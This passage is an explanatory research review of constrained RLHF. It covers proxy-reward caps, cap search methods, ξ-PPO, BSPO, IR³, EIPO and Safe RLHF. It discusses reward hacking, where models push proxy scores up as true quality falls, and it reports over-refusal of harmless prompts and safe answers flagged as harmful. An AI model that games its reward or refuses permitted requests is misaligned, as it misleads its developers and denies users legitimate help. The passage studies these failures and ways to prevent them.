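If the correlation were zero, training on A would leave B at 0, and the separate peaks would be 2 and 1, the same as the joint peak. An interaction between the proxies can also make the separate and joint peaks differ. If the formula also had a term AB, which makes raising A more valuable when B is high, the separate peaks for uncorrelated proxies would still be 2 and 1, but the joint peak would move to A = 3.33 and B = 2.67. Moskovitz and colleagues studied one pair of proxies and did not vary the correlation, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations. Whichever is right, capped training in their experiments did better with the joint caps than with the separate ones, and moving the joint caps 10% up or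 down made the result worse.

Correlation between A and B also limits where the fitted surface is reliable. In the example, runs on A alone follow the line B = 0.8A, and runs on B alone follow A = 0.8B. Any mixture of the two with positive weights stays between those lines. The joint peak is outside them, because reaching it takes a negative multiplier on B. A surface fitted to such runs would have to extrapolate to the peak, and a strict enough mask would exclude it. Equality constraints can take training to the peak, so a procedure that measures the true reward under capped training has an advantage.

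### Searching for the caps during one run

The single-run procedure proposes a pair of caps, trains until both proxies reach them, measures the evaluation score, and uses the result to propose another pair. The proposals come from the *Nelder-Mead* method, published in 1965, which uses only scores, not slopes. For two caps, the method keeps three cap pairs, which form a triangle, and repeatedly tries to replace the lowest-scoring pair.

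This example uses the same true reward and starts with the corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), where the first number is A's cap and the second is B's. The corners' scores are 0, 1.75 and 0.75, so (0, 0) is the worst. The midpoint of the other two corners is (0.25, 0.25).

*Reflection* moves the worst corner through that midpoint to the same distance on the other side, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 2.5. This beats every corner, so the direction looks promising, and *expansion* tries going twice as far from the midpoint. The expanded pair, (0.75, 0.75), scores 3.38 and replaces (0, 0). The next three rounds work in the same way:

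| Round | Worst corner | Reflected pair | Second pair tried | New corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), score 0 | (0.5, 0.5), score 2.50 | Expansion to (0.75, 0.75), score 3.38 | Expanded pair |
| 2 | (0, 0.5), score 0.75 | (1.25, 0.25), score 3.88 | Expansion to (1.88, 0.13), score 4.22 | Expanded pair |
| 3 | (0.5, 0), score 1.75 | (2.13, 0.88), score 4.97 | Expansion to (2.94, 1.31), score 4.02 | Reflected pair |
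| 4 | (0.75, 0.75), score 3.38 | (3.25, 0.25), score 2.88 | Contraction to (1.38, 0.63), score 4.47 | Contracted pair |

In round 3 the expansion overshoots, so the reflected pair stays. In round 4 the reflection overshoots and scores below both of the better corners. The next step, *contraction*, is to test a pair halfway between the worst corner and the midpoint. If that pair had failed to beat the worst corner, the last step would have been *shrinking*, which keeps the best corner and moves the others halfway towards it. Here (1.88, 0.13) would have moved to (2, 0.5), and (0.75, 0.75) to (1.44, 0.81). If a reflected pair scores between the best and middle corners, it replaces the worst one and no second pair is tested.

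After four rounds, the best corner is (2.13, 0.88), which scores 4.97 out of a possible 5. The search has tried 11 cap pairs, including the first three. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same distances for all four moves and did not tune them. They wrote the comparisons in their published pseudocode as though lower scores were better, so anyone implementing it has to reverse them.

### Making the search work inside a training run

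Scoring a cap pair takes one line of arithmetic in the example, but in practice the model has to be trained to reach each pair, starting from where training for the previous pair ended. Moskovitz and colleagues made three adjustments to limit the computation this takes.

The search starts from a triangle near the base model's own scores, made by applying small random changes to them. When the triangle could start anywhere, the search proposed pairs that the model could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Such pairs are hard to reach when the proxies are correlated. In the two-proxy example, reaching A = 2 and B = 1 requires a KL divergence of 2.5, whereas reaching A = 2 and B = −1 requires 11.4.

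Each cap pair may also use at most one eighth of the training budget. The runs lasted 256,000 steps, so each pair gets up to 32,000 steps, or 25 policy updates. If training hasn't reached the pair by then, the search uses the model's current evaluation score. This prevents an impossible target from using up the whole run, but it gives the pair a score measured at a different point. If the caps are far too high and time runs out while the model is near the true-reward peak, the search records the excessive caps as good, and a later run with time to reach them would overoptimize.

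Finally, if both caps in a new proposal are within 5% of a pair that training has already reached, the search reuses the earlier score and does no further training. This saves training but makes the search coarser. For an intent cap of 0.48, the 5% margin runs from 0.456 to 0.504, while Moskovitz and colleagues' plots of the surface cover only about 0.42 to 0.52. With METEOR held fixed, the search can hardly separate one half of the intent range from the other.

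Reusing earlier scores also assumes that a cap pair has one fixed score, although two policies with the same average proxy rewards can differ in quality. Dai and colleagues found that their constraint held the proxy reward near its cap while the gold reward kept changing. A score recorded early in the run may therefore be out of date when the search uses it.

### What each procedure costs

| | Surface fit | Nelder-Mead search |
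|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 to find the caps, 1 to use them | 1 double-length run |
| Training steps | About 1.41 million | 256,000 |
| Time on one A100 processor | 88 to 110 hours | About 20 hours |
| True-reward evaluations | 200 | Not reported |

The search needs less than a fifth of the training that the surface fit does. Moskovitz and colleagues don't say how many true-reward evaluations it used, but the time limit allows a rough estimate. The budget covers eight cap pairs if each uses its full allowance, and more if training reaches some of them sooner. So the search probably used far fewer evaluations than the surface fit, perhaps a few dozen at most.

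Each evaluation averages over many replies, so it can require many true labels. If people had to rate 100 replies for each evaluation, the surface fit would take 20,000 labels, and a search over 12 cap pairs would take 1,200. The search also used data that these counts leave out. The experiment rescaled the six metrics using the range of values seen in the ten single-proxy runs, so the score that guided the search depended on runs that the search was meant to make unnecessary. Human ratings on a fixed scale would not have this problem.

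### How good the caps are

Nelder-Mead climbs from its starting point, so it can stop at a local maximum, and in general it isn't guaranteed to reach even that. Moskovitz and colleagues plot one search that stopped at a local maximum of the fitted surface and another that found the global one. They don't report how often each happened.

The search can also miss good policies that training has already produced. In one plotted run, the model passed through a region of high evaluation scores between one cap pair and the next, but the search missed this region because it checks the true reward only after the model reaches the new pair. Checking along the way would help but would require more true labels. The best cap pair may not be the last one tested, so a developer should save the model at every pair or be prepared to train it again.

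Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the region of reachable cap pairs was small, so there was a moderate chance that the initial triangle already contained a reasonable pair. The search did produce a model with a good evaluation score after much less training, but they did not compare it with training on randomly chosen cap pairs from the same region, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

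### More than two proxies

Composite rewards often have more than two components, and the two procedures scale very differently:

| Capped proxies | Corners in Nelder-Mead | Measurements from 5 runs per proxy | Coefficients at degree 10 | Coefficients at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 300 | 286 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 500 | 3,003 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,000 | 184,756 | 66 |

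A degree-10 surface isn't feasible with more than about three proxies. A quadratic surface needs far fewer coefficients and may be good enough close to a single peak, but it can't represent several peaks.

Each additional proxy adds one corner to the Nelder-Mead search. An ordinary round replaces only one corner, so moving the whole set takes more rounds when there are more proxies. A shrinking step moves every corner except the best, and each moved corner needs a new measurement. With ten proxies, that takes ten stretches of training.

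Moskovitz and colleagues also tried the search with three proxies by adding BLEU. Over three random seeds, the result again had a higher evaluation score than ordinary weighted training, with a third of the total training steps. The weighted method had 15 tuning runs, so a third of its total is roughly 640,000 to 680,000 steps. That is more than twice as many as the two-proxy search used, for one additional cap. Adding BLEU also made the test easier, because BLEU is one of six equally weighted metrics in the evaluation score, so training on it directly raised part of the true reward.

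### Bayesian optimization as an alternative

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest replacing Nelder-Mead with *Bayesian optimization*, which uses the measurements so far to build a statistical model of how the score depends on the caps. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all cap pairs as jointly normal. Scores of nearby pairs are strongly correlated, so each measurement makes the predictions for nearby pairs more precise. For any untested pair, the model gives a predicted score and a standard deviation.

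A formula then picks the next pair to test. A common one is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a pair would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best score is 4.5. One pair has a predicted score of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted score of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvements are 0.11 and 0.31, so the search tests the second pair, even though its predicted score is lower.

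This would address several of Nelder-Mead's weaknesses. The search would extend beyond the nearest peak, and one unlucky measurement would be less likely to throw it off course. It could also use checks made between cap pairs. If training ran out of time, the developer could record the score at the averages the model had reached.

The closest later work applies Bayesian optimization to weights instead of caps. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread a reward model's score for a whole response over its individual tokens. They estimated each token's contribution with several methods and used Bayesian optimization to choose each method's weight. The search ran for 25 trials, each with a short PPO run on 80 samples. This shows that language-model training can be run inside such a search with modest compute.

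But the search scored each trial with the reward model on validation prompts and never used the true reward. A search for caps can't work that way, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so the highest caps would nearly always look best.

Koo and colleagues used an outside judge, GPT-4 Turbo, for the final comparison. On a helpfulness dataset, the policy trained with optimized weights on two token-scoring methods, SHAP and LIME, beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary training. Adding a third method lowered the figure to 51%. Perhaps 25 trials were too few to search the larger space of weights, or the third method may have been unhelpful.

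*LMUnit* (2024) uses Bayesian optimization to weight separate quality scores so that their total agrees with human preferences between existing responses. Testing a set of weights involves no training, so it takes little compute but can't show where a score stops being useful once a model optimizes it.

Bayesian optimization also struggles with many dimensions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) tested a version that learns from comparisons on a standard mathematical test function. It worked with five variables, although a neural-network method reached the same error with a fifth of the query budget, and it became computationally infeasible with 50. Few composite rewards have 50 components to cap, so the number of queries is the more immediate obstacle. The ten-variable test allowed 4,000 queries, and in a search for caps each query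 would require further training and a new round of true labels.

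## Does capped training beat weighted training?

Moskovitz and colleagues found caps of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, then trained GPT-2 with four capped methods and compared them with ordinary weighted training. Two of the four scored better in evaluation than the weighted method. The only independent test seems to be one on a larger model, and its results were less favorable to capping.

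### Four ways to use the same caps

In the table, V is a proxy's average under the trained policy, θ is its cap, and w is a fixed weight. The Greek letters in two of the names stand for the Lagrange multipliers.

| Method | Objective | After a proxy reaches its cap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (weighted) | Maximize the sum of wV, with the KL divergence held near a target | The weight stays the same, so the proxy can keep rising |
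| PPO-SAT | Minimize the sum of w × (score − θ)² | Moving past the cap lowers the reward |
| μ-PPO | Minimize the KL divergence, with every V ≥ θ | The proxy's weight falls towards zero |
| All-PPO | Maximize the sum of wV, with every V ≤ θ | A growing penalty offsets the proxy's weight |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize the KL divergence, with every V = θ | The weight adjusts to hold the average there, and can go below zero |

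The weighted baseline also limited KL divergence. The weight on its KL penalty rose when the divergence was above 0.5 and fell when it was below, so the weight was a kind of Lagrange multiplier. The experiment therefore compares limits on the proxies with a limit on divergence.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO differ most when proxies are correlated. In the earlier two-proxy example, the true reward peaks at 5 when A = 2 and B = 1. μ-PPO leaves B at 1.6, because it can't give B a negative weight, and the true reward is 4.64. ξ-PPO brings B back to 1 and reaches 5. The best policy with fixed, non-negative weights scores 4.78. So a minimum constraint can do worse than well-chosen weights even when both caps are exactly right.

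All-PPO rewards a proxy with weight w and penalizes it with the multiplier λ on its cap, so the policy step maximizes the sum of (w − λ)V. This pushes the proxy up when λ is below w and down when λ is above w. When the two are equal, the objective no longer depends on the proxy, which is the same kind of tie as in Szepesvári's two-action problem. All-PPO has the same KL target as the baseline, but the KL penalty weakens whenever the divergence is under the target, so it may do little to break the tie.

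PPO-SAT has a different problem with yes-or-no scores. Its formula, as written, penalizes each reply separately, and a reply's intent score is either 1 or 0. With a cap of 0.48, the penalty is (1 − 0.48)² = 0.270 for a match and 0.48² = 0.230 for a mismatch. The average penalty is smallest when no replies match, rather than when 48% of them do. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the proxy averages only for the other three capped methods, so it is unclear whether this problem occurred in practice.

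### The results on GPT-2

Moskovitz and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, and each run lasted 128,000 steps, or 100 policy updates. To choose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT, they did 10 trial runs of each method, the same number they had used to find the caps, and kept the best setting. For PPO, they chose weights of 0.5 for METEOR and 1 for intent.

The capped methods also needed a different way to check their constraints. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward, and its early predictions were so inaccurate that constraint checks based on them gave wrong results. Using the rewards collected in each episode instead fixed this.

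μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO roughly hit both caps. μ-PPO kept raising the intent score past its cap, which may be why it finished a little behind. All-PPO stayed below the caps on average but performed worse than the other two Lagrangian methods. In one plotted run its multipliers and proxy scores swung widely, and averaging over five seeds can hide such swings.

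The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Moskovitz and colleagues give final scores only in plots, and the axis of the plot comparing them runs from 0.64 to 0.72. Rescaling the metrics makes even these differences hard to interpret. BLEU, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged only from about 0.0024 to 0.0034 in their plots of the five methods. If the single-proxy runs used for the rescaling covered a similar range, a BLEU increase of 0.001 would add about 0.17 to the evaluation score, even though someone reading the replies would be unlikely to notice the BLEU increase.

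The comparison gave each method the same number of preliminary runs, but capping had more information about the true reward. Fitting the surface used repeated measurements of the evaluation score during every run, while choosing the best of 10 weight settings needs only one measurement at the end of each run. With repeated measurements, a developer could also use a form of early stopping, keeping the weighted model from its best point in the run. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping suits composite rewards badly because the components stop being useful at different times. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test early stopping against capping.

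They suggest that the capped methods did well because training kept adjusting the weights along with the policy. The caps may instead have led to better final weights. A run with the weights fixed at ξ-PPO's final multipliers could help show which explanation is right, but they report no such run.

The tests with misplaced caps give stronger evidence that where the caps are set matters. When the caps were 10% lower, at 0.432 for intent and 0.207 for METEOR, the evaluation score rose faster at first. Training met these easier targets sooner and could begin reducing the KL divergence, but the score then leveled off at a lower value. When the caps were 10% higher, at 0.528 and 0.253, both proxies rose past the point where they were useful, and the KL term had little effect on training.

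An unreachable cap is especially risky. The multiplier keeps growing as long as the proxy is below its cap, and the formula that bounds the multipliers reduces the weight on the KL term as they grow. Capped training then becomes nearly unrestricted optimization. A developer who is unsure of the proxy point therefore has reason to err toward a lower cap.

In the longer training runs described earlier, the capped method ξ-PPO held its score better than weighted PPO with a KL target. Moskovitz and colleagues did not run the other capped methods for that long.

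Choosing weights and fitting the surface take the same amount of training, because each needs ten preliminary runs and a final run. The single-run Nelder-Mead search used less than a fifth as many steps and still ended with a higher evaluation score than tuned PPO. In that many steps, a developer using weights could complete one trial run and one final run. The reduction in training is large, although the search problem was easy.

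### A re-test with a larger model

Few researchers have since tested caps at proxy points, the values where a proxy stops helping. Much recent work on constrained training concerns the multiplier method itself. Girgis and colleagues adapted it to GRPO, and Li and colleagues made it converge more reliably, but neither group set limits at proxy points. Dai and colleagues appear to have published the only independent re-test.

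Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against learned reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They trained these proxies on 30,000 examples relabeled by a gold reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For ξ-PPO, they used a single cap, set at the most conservative proxy point from several runs. They compared ξ-PPO with PPO (with and without a KL penalty), two methods that combine four reward models, and their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

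BSPO targets responses that the proxy is likely to misjudge. A model estimates how probable each token would be in the proxy's training data. BSPO assigns a very low value to tokens with a probability below 0.0001 and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. Targeting unfamiliar tokens makes sense because, in three repeated PPO experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons when the responses contained only familiar tokens, but on only 58–62% when they contained unfamiliar ones.

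BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. With the largest proxy, it also had the best win rate against the original Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues published the capped method's gold scores and win rates only as plots, without exact figures. They also report that ξ-PPO's response lengths were less stable than any other method's.

Part of this instability may come from a change they made to the method. They used large batches and therefore had few updates, and the smooth function that bounds the multiplier responded too slowly, so they replaced it with clipping between −1 and 1. With one proxy, the KL term's weight is 1 minus the multiplier. Clipping lets the multiplier reach 1, which removes the KL term entirely, whereas the smooth function only approaches 1.

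Under BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards rose together throughout training, without the downturn in gold reward seen in ordinary PPO. The location of a proxy point therefore depends on the training method as well as on the proxy, so a cap taken from ordinary PPO runs could stop a better method too early.

This ranking is weaker evidence against capping than it appears. The researchers were testing a baseline against their own method, and they used only one proxy, so they could not test ξ-PPO's main advantage, balancing several correlated proxies. They also left ξ-PPO out of a further experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. In that experiment, ordinary PPO's Elo rating fell from 1,182 at step 79 to 1,164 at step 158, below the starting model's 1,178, while BSPO's rose from 1,225 to 1,254.

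### Limiting each response instead of the average

A simpler approach puts a ceiling on the reward for each response. With a ceiling of 2, scores of 2 and 4 both count as 2. This approach avoids multiplier oscillation because it doesn't use a multiplier.

In the normal-distribution example, a weight of 4 without a ceiling gives an average proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of −0.25. Adding a ceiling of 2 lowers the average to 2 and raises the true reward to 0.94. Capping the average instead gives a true reward of only 0.75, because the scores remain more spread out. The ceiling keeps them close to 2 because a response gains nothing by scoring above it. With the ceiling, raising the weight above 4 never takes the true reward below 0.93.

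A ceiling suits the example because the true reward depends only on each response's own score. On a yes-or-no score, a ceiling only reduces the reward for a match. Capping the intent score at 0.48 would give each match a reward of 0.48 instead of 1, which is equivalent to roughly halving the score's weight, and training would still favor making every reply match. Targeting a 48% match rate requires a limit on the average score.

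*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different reward ceilings during PPO. Lower ceilings substantially reduced hacking, much as raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Capping functions that rose quickly and then flattened gradually worked well, but one that started slowly and flattened abruptly led to hacking later in training.

A ceiling also removes useful distinctions. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied ceilings to methods that use a reward to steer a model's output during generation, without retraining. The ceiling reduced hacking, but it gave excellent responses the same reward as acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with no ceiling. A method that chose a separate threshold for each prompt did better.

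### Limiting only the part of the reward linked to hacking

A cap on the total proxy reward doesn't account for why a response scored well. For example, it treats two answers that score 5 the same, even if one got 4 points for useful content and 1 for padding while the other got 3 and 2. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the reward for useful content from the reward for flaws such as padding, and constrain only the latter.

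Their method starts from a model that has already gone through RLHF. They first train a new reward network to pick out that model's response when it is mixed with four from the original model. The network learns a score that accounts for what RLHF changed. They then use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a small number of active features, to express this score as the sum of each feature's contribution.

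Next, they take a set of responses that people have labeled as hacked. Features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual on these responses form the "hacking" part of the reward, and the rest form the "clean" part. Further training solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{clean}}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{hack}}] \le \varepsilon$$

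Here π_E is the model after RLHF, and β is the weight that keeps the repaired model close to it. The limit ε is typically 10–20% of the hacking part's original average. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Beigi and colleagues compared the constraint with two simpler methods that use the same split. One trained on the clean part alone, and the other also subtracted the hacking part with a fixed weight. The first two columns of results below come from a test with a known gold reward, the third from a test of excessive length, and the last from a test of excessive caution.

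| Method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| PPO with clipped rewards | 3.72 | 1.48 | 53.8% | 19.5% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on the hacking part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
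| Constraint on the hacking part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

All three uses of the split did much better than general limits on the reward or the KL divergence. With the constraint, the proxy reward fell from 5.38 to 4.80 while the gold reward rose by 0.83. Simply dropping the hacking part achieved 0.69 of that gain, so most of the benefit came from identifying what to remove.

The constraint and the fixed penalty performed about equally well, with small differences in both directions, but no error ranges were reported. With the constraint, the developer must choose ε and a step size instead of a penalty weight. Beigi and colleagues did not test a cap on the whole proxy, so there is still no direct comparison with ξ-PPO.

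The method also needs labeled examples of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 to 500 for each kind. If a model has found an exploit that those examples don't cover, the method may count the exploit's features as part of the clean reward, and further training would then encourage the exploit.

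## What changes when the constraint is placed on the true reward instead?

A cap on the proxy reward protects the true reward only if it is set at the right value, the proxy point. The alternative is to maximize a mixture of rewards that includes the proxy while keeping the true reward above a floor. This removes the need to find the proxy point, but someone must choose the floor and keep measuring the true reward.

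A floor set too low gives little protection. In the earlier one-proxy example, a tilted policy with an average proxy reward of m has an average true reward of 0.75 − (m − 2)²/4. If training maximizes the sum of the two averages with no KL term, it settles at m = 4, where the true reward is −0.25, the same as the base model's. A floor at the base model's level therefore allows training to lose all the true reward it had gained. A floor of 0.5 stops training at m = 3, and only a floor of 0.75, the best attainable value, stops it at the peak, m = 2.

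### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sets the floor on the true reward at its best attainable value. Its method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains agents to play video games, where the true reward is the game score. In some games points are so rare that an agent trained on the score alone learns almost nothing, so researchers add an exploration bonus, a proxy reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The main bonus in these experiments is one network's error in predicting another network's output for the current screen. This error tends to be large for unfamiliar screens.

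The bonus can also distract the agent. Chen and colleagues built a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new places every episode. The dots kept generating bonuses, and an agent trained on the sum of score and bonus did worse than one trained on the score alone.

EIPO starts from this problem:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

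The objective is to maximize the expected total of score plus bonus, with a constraint on the expected total score. Taken literally, the constraint allows only policies with the best possible score, so the bonus can only break ties among them. In practice, the bonus is useful because it helps training find such a policy.

The best possible score is unknown, because finding a policy that achieves it is the whole task. Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the true reward alone and use its current score as a stand-in. With a multiplier α on the constraint, the problem becomes

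$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{mix}}} \; \min_{\pi_{\text{true}}} \; J^{\alpha}_{\text{mix}}(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - \alpha\, J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{true}})$$

The first term counts each point of score 1 + α times and each unit of bonus once. The true-reward-only policy minimizes the expression by scoring as high as it can. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the true-reward-only policy learns from those games until the objective stops improving.
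2. The true-reward-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from those games, again until progress stops.
3. The multiplier falls if the mixed policy has the higher estimated score and rises if it has the lower one.

Learning from the other policy's games reduces the data needed. Each update reweights an action by how likely the learning policy is to take it compared with the policy that played the game. This works only while the two policies remain similar. Chen and colleagues tried switching roles at every iteration, but this hurt performance, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn.

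Suppose one route through a game earns 10 points and no bonus, and another earns 4 points and a bonus of 12. The mixed policy takes the second route as long as α is below 1. If the true-reward-only policy has learned the first route, it scores 6 more points than the mixed policy, so α rises. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and used a step size of 0.005. With those values, each update adds 0.03 to α, and the mixed policy changes routes after 17 updates. If the true-reward-only policy has found no points, the mixed policy scores 4 more, so α falls and the bonus gains relative weight.

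The stand-in also makes the multiplier α usable, because the mixed policy can beat the stand-in, which allows α to fall as well as rise. No policy can beat the best attainable score, so comparing against that score could never lower α. In the one-proxy example, the mixed policy settles at m = 2 + 2/(1 + α), which reaches the peak only as α grows without limit. With the stand-in, α rose over time in most games, but in one, Carnival, it fell late in training as the score jumped.

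### Results on games and robots

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game and about 49 million frames in most runs. A randomly chosen EIPO run beat a randomly chosen score-only run with probability 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67). For training on the plain sum of score and bonus, the figure was 0.49, so adding the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. The mean scores in six games show the range:

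| Game | Score only | Score plus bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| Amidar | 1,053 | 1,037 | 901 |

The constraint did not guarantee that EIPO would score at least as high as score-only training. EIPO's mean score was lower in 12 of the 60 games for which Chen and colleagues list scores. With so few runs per game, some of these shortfalls may be due to chance.

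Two comparisons suggest that the constraint itself was useful. Chen and colleagues tried five fixed weights on the bonus in six games, and none helped consistently. They also tested a method that keeps a mixed policy close to a true-reward-only policy without constraining its score. Measured against score-only training, this method did no better than simply adding the bonus to rescaled scores.

EIPO can shrink the bonus's relative weight, 1/(1 + α), but never to zero. EIPO did badly on the racing game Enduro with a different exploration bonus, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the part of the bonus it could not remove.

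The floor on true reward can also be too low to help. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, where the proxy was a detailed hand-written reward and the true reward was success or distance covered. EIPO did not beat training on the proxy alone. A policy trained only on the true reward usually performed much worse than one trained on the proxy, so requiring EIPO to match it was a weak constraint.

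Their own method, HEPO, requires the mixed policy to do at least as well as a policy trained only on the proxy. It beat proxy-only training with probability 0.62. In another test, twelve graduate students quickly wrote reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. With scores scaled so that performance under the experts' reward equals 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 on the students' rewards and proxy-only training averaged 0.44. Both averages exclude the top and bottom quarters of runs.

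If the proxy-only policy overoptimizes the proxy, its true reward falls during training, and HEPO's floor falls with it. Freezing a copy of that policy at the point where its true reward was highest would avoid this. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) needs no second policy because it adjusts the constraint to the agent's own progress.

### Safe RLHF constrains a learned model of harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, but it does not constrain the true reward because it measures both with learned proxies. A reward model scores helpfulness and a *cost model* scores harm, without human judgment during a training run.

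To train the two models, crowdworkers labeled each response safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. They also compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model learned from both the labels and the harmlessness comparisons, so that more harmful responses score higher and a score above zero means "unsafe". Training then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] + d \le 0$$

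where R is the reward model's score, C is the cost model's score and d adjusts how strict the limit is. Dai, Pan and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every response, but replaced it with an average because the stricter version is hard to enforce. A moving average of the cost model's outputs drives the multiplier, so any error in the cost model passes directly into the constraint.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B and ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and human labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still drew out harmful answers. The share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model much more helpful. This is good evidence that the true reward improved, but it doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from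 that of the new data.

Dai, Pan and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated all of them below Safe RLHF. The weights were widely spaced, so a better one may lie between them.

The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Pandit and colleagues, who built the fixed-penalty method described earlier, found a much higher error rate on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of these as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed with 86 of those, so it wrongly flagged at least 628 safe responses, including advice to call a locksmith. Flagging safe responses makes the constraint too strict and reduces helpfulness, while the opposite error lets harmful responses through. Pandit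 and colleagues chose the prompts and were promoting a rival cost model, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere.

They offer two explanations. One is that the cost model reacts to alarming words. The other is that comparisons outweigh the safety labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The second explanation does not fit the training formula that Dai, Pan and colleagues published, which counts both responses' labels again in every comparison. If all the responses to a prompt are safe and the model can give each one any score, that formula never puts a response above zero.

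*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the true safety function and the learned one. Evaluations can easily blur this distinction. For instance, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Safe RLHF's published cost model for both training and evaluation.

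The measured benefit of the constraint can depend on the evaluator. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the Safe RLHF constraint to best-of-n sampling. They calculate the multiplier once from a small set of prompts, then pick the response with the highest helpfulness score minus the multiplier times the cost. According to learned reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, the calculated multiplier of 0.6 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness much better than a multiplier of zero. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed between the two. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini fails to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Their explanation is plausible, but only human labels could settle which evaluator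 was right.

### How many true labels each arrangement uses

A proxy cap needs true labels only when someone sets or revises it. By the earlier estimates, finding the caps takes 1,200 to 20,000 labels, assuming 100 human ratings per evaluation. A capped training run then needs no true labels, and later runs can reuse the caps as long as the proxy points don't change.

A constraint on the true reward needs a fresh estimate at every multiplier update, because the policy has changed since the last one. With 100 labels per update, 100 updates require 10,000 labels. Comparing two policies, as EIPO does, doubles this to 20,000, and each new run needs new labels. Updating the multiplier a tenth as often would reduce these totals to 1,000 and 2,000, but the true reward could then fall for longer before the multiplier was adjusted.

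The policy updates are even more demanding. When the multiplier puts weight on the true reward, training has to assign credit to individual outputs, which an average over 100 ratings can't do. EIPO could do this because the game reports the score at every step. Where people have to supply the labels, a developer needs a learned model to score each output, so Safe RLHF ends up constraining a proxy.

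A compromise would use the learned cost model for policy updates and human labels for the multiplier. If the cost model estimated the rate of harmful responses at 1% and people found 4%, the multiplier would keep rising until people also found 1%. This corrects for a cost model that underestimates harm but still ranks responses sensibly. It fails if the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, because a higher multiplier does nothing to discourage them. Unlike the moving average in Safe RLHF, the labels would at least reveal the problem.

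### When each is preferable

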